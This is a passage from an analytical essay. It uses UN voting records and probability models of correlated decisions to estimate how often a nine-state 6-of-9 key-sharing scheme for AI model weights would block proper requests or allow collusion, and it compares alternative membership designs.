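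In the three sessions that Macon and colleagues examined in detail, which opened in 1956, 1981 and 2003, the Assembly divided into two large blocs for γ between 0.8 and 1. The blocs were East and West in the first two sessions and a richer North and a poorer South in the third. At higher γ in the 1956 session, the Eastern bloc split into a Soviet-led group, which voted no on 43% of resolutions and abstained on 10%, and a mostly Arab and Asian group, which voted no on 9% and abstained on 34%. That split would matter less for a key because, counting abstentions as refusals, the two groups withheld support from 53% and 43% of resolutions.

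All nine of Forethought's founders were in the Northern bloc in every session from 1991 to 2008 at γ = 1. Whether the US stays there depends on how the analyst builds the network. For the 2003 session, Macon and colleagues also tried a network that penalises direct yes–no disagreements separately, and another that links states to the resolutions they supported or opposed. In both, the other eight founders stayed together across all the settings the researchers selected as stable, but the US did not stay with them.

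Either way, one bloc holds enough shares to decrypt or to block, but the key restrains the US only if the US is outside that bloc. An analyst should report which states are in each bloc as well as how many blocs there are.

### Adding economic data

Votes may miss ties that would matter to a key-holder, but the method can also use other information about each state. *Understanding Geopolitical Alignments Through Covariate Augmented Spectral Clustering of Heterogeneous UNGA Voting* (Kusari, Roy and Sengupta, 2026) combined voting with income per person for each year from 1990 to 2000.

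The method starts with a network that links each state to every resolution it voted for. Votes against, abstentions and absences all count as no link, which matches how a key threshold treats them. The method scales the network so that states and resolutions with many links don't dominate, then adds similarities based on states' incomes and resolutions' topics. The leading eigenvectors of the combined matrix give each state a set of coordinates, and a standard clustering algorithm groups states whose coordinates are close together. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, K, which plays much the same role as γ.

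Kusari and colleagues tried K = 3, 4 and 5 and found a US-aligned and a China-aligned bloc each time. They settled on three because a higher K mainly subdivided existing groups. The third bloc sits between the other two, and its membership depends largely on income. Portugal voted with the West but was usually in the middle bloc because it was poorer than the core of Western Europe. Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovenia were in the middle bloc for much of the decade for the same reason. The United Arab Emirates voted much like China, yet the method placed it in the US-aligned bloc throughout.

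Kusari and colleagues link the Gulf states' position to their growing security ties with the US, but the method had no data on security. It did have data on wealth, which in this case supported the same placement. Relying on wealth can go badly wrong, as it did with North Korea. The country's income figures were missing, so the researchers filled them in with a regional average, and the method often put it in the same bloc as South Korea.

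The blocs also changed less from year to year than those the same method found without the added data. On an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more similarity than chance, consecutive years scored 0.69 to 0.98 with the added data and 0.48 to 0.70 without it. Some of this stability probably comes from income itself, which changes slowly, so it is weak evidence that the blocs are real.

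Income is the wrong variable to add to voting alignment when comparing key-holders. The nine founding states in Forethought's proposal are all rich, so adding it would make them look more alike whatever their relations with each other. Reliance on American chips or military protection would be more relevant because it directly affects whether a government could risk refusing.

### Counting in blocs

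Once the blocs are known, the simplest calculation treats each as one actor that holds several shares. Suppose Forethought's nine founders divide into the Five Eyes, the two EU members (Germany and the Netherlands) and the two East Asian states (Japan and South Korea). This gives blocs of 5, 2 and 2. The 6-of-9 rule nominally requires four states to block and six to collude. In blocs:

- The Five Eyes can block alone, because they hold five shares and a block needs four.
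- The two pairs can also block, but only together.
- The Five Eyes and either pair can collude, with seven shares.
- The two pairs together hold only four shares, so no group can decrypt without the Five Eyes.

One decision is therefore enough to block, and two are enough to collude. The rule formally treats all nine states alike, but it effectively gives the Five Eyes a veto over every use of the model.

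Bloc counting can still overstate the protection. The Five Eyes need only one more share, so they could succeed by winning over the Netherlands without Germany. Bloc counting can also understate the protection, because it assumes that members of a bloc never disagree, and allies have disagreed over Palestine and the Strait of Hormuz. A better calculation would treat states as acting together only some of the time.

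### The copying model

The simplest way to do this is the copying model that McCaul uses, with c as the probability that all the key-holders follow one common decision. If each state makes a certain choice with probability p and a coalition needs k states, then

chance of a coalition = c·p + (1 − c)·B

where B is the chance that at least k of the nine make that choice independently. The first term covers the requests on which the states copy, when all nine choose alike and any threshold is met. With c = 0.3, every pair of states has a decision correlation of 0.3.

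Take blocking first. Suppose each state refuses a proper request with probability 0.2, perhaps because of domestic politics or a missed deadline. (This rate and the one for collusion below are invented.) With independent states, the chance that no more than three refuse is

0.8⁹ + 9(0.2)(0.8⁸) + 36(0.2²)(0.8⁷) + 84(0.2³)(0.8⁶) = 0.914

so the chance of a block is 0.086, or 8.6%. With copying, it is

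0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.086 = 0.120

or 12.0%. Now suppose that each state would join an improper release with probability 0.1. The chance that at least six of nine independent states would do so is

84(0.1⁶)(0.9³) + 36(0.1⁷)(0.9²) + 9(0.1⁸)(0.9) + 0.1⁹ = 0.000064

or about 0.006%. With copying, it is

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.000064 = 0.030

or 3.0%. The same amount of correlation raises the chance of a block by two fifths and the chance of collusion by a factor of about 470.

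Both results are weighted averages of two cases, one where states copy a common decision and one where they decide independently. For blocking, the two cases are not far apart. A common decision is a refusal 20% of the time, and nine independent states block 8.6% of the time, because four refusals out of nine are not very unusual when each has a one in five chance. Giving the copying case a weight of 30% therefore doesn't raise the average much.

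Collusion is far more likely when governments copy than when they decide independently. Six independent governments would each have to make a choice that each makes only one time in ten, and the high threshold protects the key because these small probabilities multiply. When the governments copy, one such choice is enough. Requests on which they copy therefore account for nearly all of the 3.0%, while requests on which they decide independently contribute less than 0.005 percentage points.

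Correlation can even make a block less likely. If each state refused 40% of requests, nine independent states would block 52% of them, more than a single state would refuse. Copying at c = 0.3 would lower that to 48%. Forethought's designers might welcome some correlation among individually reluctant states, but only if it did not extend to improper requests.

### Equivalent coalition size

A change from 0.006% to 3.0% is hard to relate to a treaty's thresholds, which are set in numbers of states. The equivalent coalition size expresses the change as a number of states. It is the size of a coalition that would be as likely to form among independent key-holders as the actual coalition is among correlated ones.

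When states act in blocs, the chance that at least six collude is 3.0%. If nine states each joined independently with probability 0.1, at least three would join 5.3% of the time and at least four would join 0.8% of the time. The number of independent states that gives the same 3.0% chance is therefore between three and four, or about 3.3 by interpolation on a logarithmic scale. A rule that nominally requires six states to collude gives about as much protection as one that requires three or four independent states.

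For blocking, the chance to match is 12.0%. At least three independent states refuse 26.2% of the time and at least four refuse 8.6% of the time, so the equivalent size is about 3.7 independent states, slightly below the nominal 4. Colluding nominally takes two more states than blocking, but correlation removes that safety margin.

The equivalent size also depends on how likely each state is to join an improper release. If that probability is only 1%, copying gives a 0.3% chance of collusion, and the equivalent size falls to about 2. Collusion is less likely than before, but correlation has removed a larger share of the protection, because six independent states would almost never collude at that rate. An equivalent size should therefore always be reported with the probability used to calculate it.

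### How far the answer depends on the model

Kirsch's *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* describes a "common belief" model that includes the copying model as an extreme case. For each proposal, the model randomly draws a probability of voting yes, which represents the general mood, and every voter votes independently with that probability. The more the mood varies from one proposal to the next, the more correlated the votes are.

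In the copying model, the mood is usually neutral but is sometimes so strong that every state agrees. Two common alternatives let the mood vary smoothly. A beta-binomial model draws the shared probability from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. A one-factor normal model gives each state a score that is partly shared and partly its own, and the state acts if its score passes a cutoff. The analyst can set both models so that every pair of states has the same decision correlation, 0.3, and each state has the same individual rates as before. In the normal model, the underlying scores must then have a correlation of about 0.51 for refusals and 0.57 for collusion.

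The last row of the table uses the blocs of 5, 2 and 2 instead. Each bloc always acts as one and decides independently of the others. The average correlation over all 36 pairs is then 0.33, close to 0.3.

| Model | Chance of a block | Equivalent size (nominal 4) | Chance of collusion | Equivalent size (nominal 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent states | 8.6% | 4 | 0.006% | 6 |
| Copying | 12.0% | 3.7 | 3.0% | 3.3 |
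| Beta-binomial | 20.4% | 3.2 | 3.4% | 3.2 |
| One-factor normal | 19.9% | 3.2 | 3.4% | 3.2 |
| Three perfect blocs | 23.2% | 3.1 | 1.9% | 3.6 |

The result for collusion is fairly robust. In all four correlated models, the chance of collusion is between 1.9% and 3.4%, hundreds of times the independent figure, and the equivalent size is between 3 and 4. The result for blocking depends much more on the model. Correlation hardly matters in the copying model, but it more than doubles the chance of a block in the smooth models. The models differ because a moderately hostile mood, which the copying model doesn't allow for, is enough to produce four refusals.

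UN votes can help an analyst choose between the models. With a refusal rate of 20%, five to eight of the nine states refuse on 1.4% of requests under the copying model and 13% under the beta-binomial model. All nine refuse on 6% of requests under the copying model and 0.9% under the beta-binomial. An analyst could compare the number of uneven splits in a key-holder group's voting record with the number of unanimous refusals. The 2025 vote on AI in nuclear command, in which seven of the nine founders voted no or abstained, is the kind of split that the copying model rarely produces.

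In Kirsch's model, a shared mood can only make voters more alike, so every correlation is zero or positive. The model therefore can't describe a group that contains both American and Chinese allies, whose decisions may be negatively correlated. For such a group, an analyst would need to give each bloc its own mood and let the moods move in opposite directions.

Kirsch also considers voters who influence each other directly instead of responding to a common mood. In a very large population, these voters behave much like independent ones until their influence on each other passes a critical strength, when most of them suddenly take the same side. Nine governments are too few for such a sharp transition, but a modest increase in pressure can still have a disproportionate effect when each government is watching the others.

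### Whether a different threshold helps

With independent states, a designer worried about collusion can raise the threshold, at the price of more blocking. Correlation makes that a worse bargain.

| Threshold | Block: independent | Block: copying | Block: beta-binomial | Collusion: independent | Collusion: copying | Collusion: beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 7.4% | 13.9% | 0.09% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
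| 6 of 9 | 8.6% | 12.0% | 20.4% | 0.006% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 7 of 9 | 26.2% | 24.3% | 29.0% | 0.0003% | 3.0% | 1.8% |

Under the copying model, raising the threshold from 6 of 9 to 7 of 9 doubles the chance of a block and barely reduces the chance of collusion. Even requiring all nine states would leave the chance of collusion at 3.0%, because all nine join when they copy. Under the beta-binomial model, raising the threshold to 7 of 9 roughly halves the chance of collusion, which might justify the extra blocking. If the states were independent, it would cut that chance by a factor of about 20.

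*The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (Kirsch and Langner, 2012) examines which voting weights bring a council's decisions closest to the popular vote when each member votes as the majority of its own population wants. It finds that if a common mood affects voters in every country, all choices of weights perform about equally well for large populations. Giving some key-holders extra shares would be similarly ineffective against copying, because the distribution of shares doesn't affect a unanimous decision. A designer would do better to reduce c itself, for instance by adding a member that doesn't depend on the same patron.

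### Correlation in the theory of voting power

These calculations belong to an older field that measures how much influence a voting rule gives each voter. In 1946 Lionel Penrose defined a voter's power as the probability that their vote changes the result, assuming that all voters decide independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. Under the 6-of-9 rule, a key-holder's vote changes the result when exactly five of the other eight approve, which happens in 56 of the 256 possible combinations, or 21.9% of the time.

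Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, point out that such figures depend on a model in which people vote by tossing coins, though they look like mathematical facts about a rule. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested that model on American and European elections and rejected it. If a million people voted by tossing coins, each side's share would typically be within a tenth of a percentage point of 50%. Real elections are seldom that close, because events and campaigns move many voters at once. The coin-toss model implies that one voter's chance of deciding an election is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. In the data, it is roughly inversely proportional to the number itself, so the model overstates the power of voters in large electorates.

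When c = 0.3, all nine key-holding states follow a common decision on 30% of requests, and no single state can change the result on those requests. If each state approves half of all requests, this copying lowers its chance of being decisive from 21.9% to 15.3%.

Correlation can also make a powerless state look influential. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, writes a voter's power as the probability that a proposal passes given that the voter says yes, minus the same probability given a no. For independent voters, this difference equals the chance of being decisive. In the copying example, this difference is 45%, three times the true chance of being decisive, because a state's vote predicts the result whenever it copies everybody else. An analyst who estimated power from how often each government was on the winning side would overestimate it for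 the same reason.

In 1977 the mathematician Guillermo Owen adapted power measures to groups that have agreed to act together, which he called prior unions. His method first treats each union as a single player. If the unions join a coalition in random order, a union's power is the share of orders in which its arrival brings the coalition to the threshold. The method then divides each union's power among its members, taking account of what each could achieve by cooperating with other unions. With blocs of 5, 2 and 2 states, the bloc of five reaches the threshold in four of the six possible orders, so it has two thirds of the power, and each pair has one sixth. Each member of the five receives 13.3% of the total and each member of a pair 8.3%, compared with 11.1% for every state without unions.

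Owen's method shows how blocs redistribute influence, which the copying model can't do because it treats all nine states alike. But Owen's method shares the main weakness of bloc counting, because it fixes the unions in advance and assumes they are perfectly cohesive at the first stage. An analyst could combine Owen's method with the copying model by letting each bloc act as a union with some probability and as separate states the rest of the time.

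Blocs may also form because of the key itself, as Gelman's title suggests. Suppose that five of the nine key-holders consider settling their position by an internal majority vote and then all voting that way. The other four consider doing the same, with three votes needed to approve. If every government is otherwise equally likely to approve or refuse, the chance that a given state's choice decides the result is as follows:

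| | The four stay separate | The four form a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| The five stay separate | 21.9% for all | 7.8% for the five, 30.5% for the four |
| The five form a bloc | 35.2% for the five, 6.3% for the four | 11.7% for the five, 18.8% for the four |

Each group gains influence by forming a bloc, whatever the other group does. But if both form one, all nine states have less influence than they started with. A key-sharing treaty would therefore give governments a motive to coordinate even if they had no history of doing so, and no analysis of UN votes could detect that motive in advance. A treaty might forbid binding agreements on how to use shares, but the ban would be hard to enforce against allies who consult each other every day.

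Kirsch has a more basic objection to designing rules around measured correlations, which is that constitutions are meant to last, while correlations within a country can change in a few years. For long-term institutions he therefore prefers a rule based on independence, even though it can fail in his own models. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, call for a unified approach to power under the rules alone and power given how voters actually behave, which would let a treaty's drafters report both.

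Kirsch's argument for assuming independence is stronger for a parliament than for a key. He was choosing fair weights for countries of different sizes, and assuming independence favours small countries, which he thought needed more protection. For a key, the same assumption understates the chance of collusion by a factor of hundreds if the states are even moderately correlated. Drafters who distrust a particular estimate of c can use a range of values instead. Under the copying model, the chance of collusion is roughly c times the chance that one government would misuse the key, so even c = 0.05 gives 0.5%, about 80 times the figure for independent states.

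## A worked estimate for allied and for mixed key-holders

A published voting list is enough to try the whole procedure on two groups, both under a 6-of-9 rule. The first is Forethought's nine founders. The second is an invented mixed group of the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, China, India, Brazil, South Africa and Saudi Arabia.

### The votes

The votes come from the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025), which lists each state's vote on the economic texts of autumn 2025. It has 45 recorded votes, and none of the 14 states in the two groups missed a vote or later corrected one. Consensus decisions, which distort most samples of UN votes, are almost absent. The United Nations' *Report of the Second Committee* (2025) recommends 41 draft resolutions and two draft decisions to the Assembly, and only one of these 43 drafts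 passed without a vote. The other 42 drafts account for 42 of the recorded votes, and the remaining three votes were on amendments that failed.

On 31 of the list's 45 votes, however, the US voted no and the other 13 states all voted yes, so they can't be used to distinguish among those 13. A second sample therefore adds the first 21 votes, in printed order, from the United Nations list for the First Committee. They run from a text on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East to operative paragraph 7 of a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament. The stopping point is arbitrary, and 16 of the 21 votes concern paragraphs of the Japanese resolution.

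| State | Second Committee (yes–abstain–no) | First Committee (yes–abstain–no) | Approvals out of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2–0–43 | 10–6–5 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 37–5–3 | 18–3–0 | 55 |
| Canada | 36–5–4 | 20–1–0 | 56 |
| Australia | 37–5–3 | 20–1–0 | 57 |
| New Zealand | 37–5–3 | 15–5–1 | 52 |
| Netherlands | 39–4–2 | 20–1–0 | 59 |
| Germany | 39–4–2 | 20–1–0 | 59 |
| Japan | 38–5–2 | 21–0–0 | 59 |
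| South Korea | 37–6–2 | 21–0–0 | 58 |
| China | 41–1–3 | 10–2–9 | 51 |
| India | 42–1–2 | 5–12–4 | 47 |
| Brazil | 41–1–3 | 13–8–0 | 54 |
| South Africa | 41–0–4 | 12–9–0 | 53 |
| Saudi Arabia | 42–0–3 | 14–7–0 | 56 |

The First Committee votes could not replace the others, because Japan and South Korea voted yes every time, which would leave their correlations undefined. A larger file such as the Dag Hammarskjöld Library dataset would not necessarily help. All 12 of the American yes votes in this sample were on paragraphs or failed amendments, which that dataset omits. Under the same selection rule, the US would therefore have no approvals, and its correlation with any other state could not be measured.

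### Agreement, correlation and blocs

As before, the agreement scores give half credit when one state abstains, while the correlations count an abstention as a refusal. For example, the US approved 12 of the 66 texts and Britain 55, and Britain approved all 12 that the US did. Their correlation is

(12/66 − 12/66 × 55/66) / √(12/66 × 54/66 × 55/66 × 11/66) = 0.21

although their agreement score is only 0.33. The US refuses so often that it seldom matches Britain, but a British refusal still makes an American one slightly more likely.

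| Measure | Forethought nine, 45 votes | Forethought nine, 66 votes | Mixed nine, 45 votes | Mixed nine, 66 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Mean correlation | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Effective number, variance formula | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Effective number, participation ratio | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Votes with at least six approvals | 37 | 57 | 36 | 47 |

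Going by correlation, the founders amount to fewer than two independent key-holders and the mixed group to between three and five, although the two groups look fairly similar on agreement alone. The US approval rate differs a lot from the others, but the version of the variance formula that allows for this gives nearly the same results on 66 votes (1.5 for the founders and 4.9 for the mixed group).

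Two states go in the same bloc if their correlation is above a cut-off, and any cut-off from 0.22 to 0.42 gives the same blocs on the 66 votes. Among the founders, eight states form a bloc with a mean correlation of 0.79, and the US stands alone. New Zealand is the least correlated with the rest of the bloc and is the only member whose correlation with the US is negative (−0.33). In the mixed group, Germany, Japan and Britain form one bloc, the other five states form a second with a mean correlation of 0.55, and the US is again alone.

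Those five, called the G77 five below, all belong to the Group of 77 and China, the main caucus of developing countries at the UN. The caucus sponsored 15 of the texts in the Second Committee sample, and all five voted for every one. Some of their correlation therefore comes from loyalty to a shared negotiating position on development, which might matter little when they decide whether to decrypt a model.

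If the 66 votes had been requests to decrypt, the founders would have blocked nine and the mixed group 19. In eight of those 19 cases, at least four of the five G77 members refused, which was enough to block the request without anyone else. In six others, the US, Germany, Japan and Britain all refused. So each side of the mixed group would have blocked the other fairly often.

### From votes to costly decisions

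These correlations need two adjustments before they can be applied to key-holding decisions, because UN votes have little consequence for the states casting them and treaty allies may come under pressure that routine votes don't show. A simple way to include both is to extend the copying model so that each request falls into one of three cases. In the first, all nine states decide independently. In the second, each voting bloc acts as one, independently of the others. In the third, the US and its treaty allies make one common decision and every other state decides alone.

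The chances of refusing a proper request (20%) and joining an improper release (10%) are the same invented rates as before. They give these results for each case:

| Case | Forethought nine: block | Forethought nine: collude | Mixed nine: block | Mixed nine: collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 8.6% | 0.006% | 8.6% | 0.006% |
| Voting blocs act as one | 20% | 10% | 23.2% | 1.9% |
| Treaty allies follow the US | 20% | 10% | 20.5% | 0.8% |

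The founders' bloc of eight can decrypt or block without help, so one bad decision is enough for either. In the mixed group, the G77 five are one share short of decrypting and need either the US or the bloc of three to join them. The chance of that is 10% × 19%, or 1.9%.

The starting weight for the second case is the average measured correlation within blocs, which is 0.79 among the founders and 0.60 in the mixed group. The estimate therefore starts with blocs acting as one on 79% of requests among the founders and 60% in the mixed group.

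The first adjustment lowers these weights because states that vote together do not reliably take costly action together. Only 31% of the states that condemned Russia's invasion in March 2022 later sanctioned Russia, although all nine founders did. The low estimate therefore multiplies the weights by 0.31, the middle one by 0.65, and the high one by 1. The analogy is rough because the share of states that joined a coalition is not a correlation. The sanctions record is better evidence for lowering the weights than for how much to lower them.

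The second adjustment adds the treaty case on 0%, 15% or 30% of requests, shares that are also guesses. The low value reflects the allies' refusals over the Strait of Hormuz, and the others allow for pressure like that before the vote on shipping emissions. New Zealand stays outside the treaty bloc because its guarantee is suspended. Brazil also stays outside, although it has been in a defence pact with the US, the Rio Treaty, since 1947. Its correlation with the US is −0.80, the lowest of any pair in either group, so a rule that raised the correlation of all treaty partners would be badly wrong for Brazil.

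With t as the share of requests under treaty pressure and v as the adjusted weight for voting blocs, the overall chance is

t × treaty case + (1 − t) × [v × bloc case + (1 − v) × independent case]

For the founders' middle estimate, v is 0.79 × 0.65, or 0.51, and the chance of collusion is 0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × (0.51 × 10% + 0.49 × 0.006%), or 5.9%. The steps towards the middle estimates look like this:

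| Step | Forethought nine: block | Forethought nine: collude | Mixed nine: block | Mixed nine: collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes alone | 17.6% | 7.9% | 17.3% | 1.1% |
| After the discount for cheap votes | 14.4% | 5.1% | 14.3% | 0.74% |
| After adding treaty pressure | 15.3% | 5.9% | 15.2% | 0.76% |

Treaty pressure changes the founders' result only slightly, because a bloc of eight that follows the US can do no more than a bloc of eight that excludes it. It matters a great deal to the US which bloc forms, but the chance of collusion doesn't reflect that difference.

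### Low, middle and high estimates

| | Forethought nine: low | Middle | High | Mixed nine: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number, variance formula | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Chance of a block | 11% | 15% | 18% | 11% | 15% | 18% |
| Equivalent blocking size (nominal 4) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Chance of collusion | 2.5% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 0.36% | 0.76% | 1.0% |
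| Equivalent colluding size (nominal 6) | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

"Low" and "high" refer to the amount of correlation. All of these numbers are illustrative. They come from one autumn's votes, two thirds of them from one committee, and the arithmetic is far more precise than the assumptions behind it. The gap between the two groups is more reliable than any single figure, because the mixed group's highest chance of collusion is less than half the founders' lowest, and doubling or halving the invented discount would not close the gap.

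The model probably biases the comparison toward the founders on collusion and toward the mixed group on blocking. It assumes the US and the G77 five are independent when blocs form, although their correlations range from −0.46 to −0.80, so it overstates how often they would collude. It also gives every state the same 20% chance of refusing a proper request, which is a strange assumption for a group containing rivals. Suppose each of the G77 five refuses 60% of requests, perhaps because most requests come from the US or its allies. The middle estimate of the mixed group's chance of a block then rises from 15% to 58%, because four refusals are enough for a block and five members are now likely to refuse.

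### Changing the members, the shares or the rule

The same calculation can compare designs. Every row below uses the middle assumptions, with the weight for voting blocs recalculated for the states involved.

| Design | Chance of a block | Chance of collusion | Who can block without other blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought nine | 15% | 5.9% | Any four of the eight partners |
| Three founders swapped | 17% | 2.3% | Any four of the five remaining partners |
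| Four founders swapped | 21% | 0.9% | The four partners, or the four new members |
| Forethought nine, US consent also required | 29% | 1.9% | The US, or any four partners |
| Mixed nine | 15% | 0.8% | Any four of the G77 five |
| Mixed group, three shares for each voting bloc | 15% | 2.6% | No bloc |
| Mixed nine, three shares required from each side | 27% | 0.3% | Any two of the US and its allies, or any three of the G77 five |

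Replacing Canada, Australia and New Zealand with Brazil, India and South Africa cuts the chance of collusion by more than half. Most of the remaining chance comes from treaty pressure, because the US and its five remaining allies still hold six shares, exactly the number needed. Replacing South Korea with Saudi Arabia as well leaves them one share short. A designer who could make only a few changes should therefore count the shares the US and its allies would hold together, and aim for five.

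The swaps add a few points of blocking and also remove members chosen for their intelligence ties or their role in the chip supply. Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies, arguing that each would fear domination by the others and insist on checks. It encourages China to join, but only as a non-founding member, because it presumes the US would reject China as a founder. Non-founding members would hold no part of the key. The mixed nine may be better key-holders in theory than any group that could actually reach an agreement.

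The effect of capping each bloc's shares depends largely on how the treaty defines a bloc. Voting records put the US in a bloc of its own. A limit of three shares per bloc would therefore allow three for the US, one each for Germany, Japan and Britain, and one each for China, India and Brazil, leaving South Africa and Saudi Arabia with none. No bloc could obstruct the others alone, but the US and its three allies would together hold six shares, so the chance of collusion would be more than three times that of the uncapped mixed group. A cap of five shares that counted the US and its treaty allies as one bloc would avoid this and produce the same balance as the four-member swap.

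Under the 6-of-9 rule, the mixed group already needs at least one share from each side, because the G77 states hold only five shares and the US and its allies only four. Raising the minimum to three from each side cuts the chance of collusion by about half, but it also lets any two of the four governments on the American side block all use of the model.

For Forethought's own group, the equivalent change is to require American consent in addition to the six shares. This would prevent the partners from decrypting the model without the US, which the sample suggests is a plausible danger. The US refused 54 of the 66 texts, and on 45 of those at least six partners approved. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept a rule that lets a large majority overrule one of them if they are unsure which of them it would be, but the US would have little doubt that it would be the state overruled.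 An American veto would probably make Washington more willing to sign up to the key, but it would nearly double the chance of a block and would not stop the US from using the model when its partners comply.

### Whether the key restrains the United States

If the US took over the data centres, it would need five of its eight partners to help it decrypt the weights.

Suppose each partner would approve such a request 10% of the time on its own, but follows the US with some further probability. The partners might each decide independently whether to follow, or American pressure might sway either all of them or none.

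| Chance that a partner follows the US | US gets five partners: each decides separately | US gets five partners: all follow or none do |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 10% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 20% |
| 30% | 13% | 30% |
| 50% | 48% | 50% |

If each partner has a 50% chance of following the US, the key restrains it little better than a coin toss would, whether partners decide separately or move together. Below 50%, the kind of pressure matters more than its average strength. If partners decide separately, a 10% chance of following leaves the key a strong restraint. If one threat moves them all, the same 10% makes the US more than ten times as likely to succeed as it would be if they decided separately. A 7-of-9 rule would help only when partners decide separately. With a 30% chance of following, it would cut the American chance of success from 13% to 3% in that case, but leave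 it at 30% when partners move together.

The partners' closeness to each other can also weaken the restraint, even if none of them follows the US. If the eight copied one another on 51% of requests, as in the middle estimate, the US would get the five approvals it needs about 5% of the time, compared with 0.04% if they decided independently. A cohesive group restrains the US better than an independent one only if each partner would approve the request more than about 60% of the time. Eight independent governments would then usually supply five approvals, while a bloc would sometimes refuse as a whole. Designers presumably expect partners to be reluctant to approve a request this alarming, and in that case they restrain the US best when they decide independently.

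The voting lists are almost no help in choosing a row of the table. All eight partners approved six of the 12 texts that the US supported, and all but New Zealand approved the other six. But these texts were the partners' own proposals, two of them amendments from the EU and ten of them paragraphs of Japan's resolution. The sample contains no American proposals, so it doesn't show whether the partners would refuse one.
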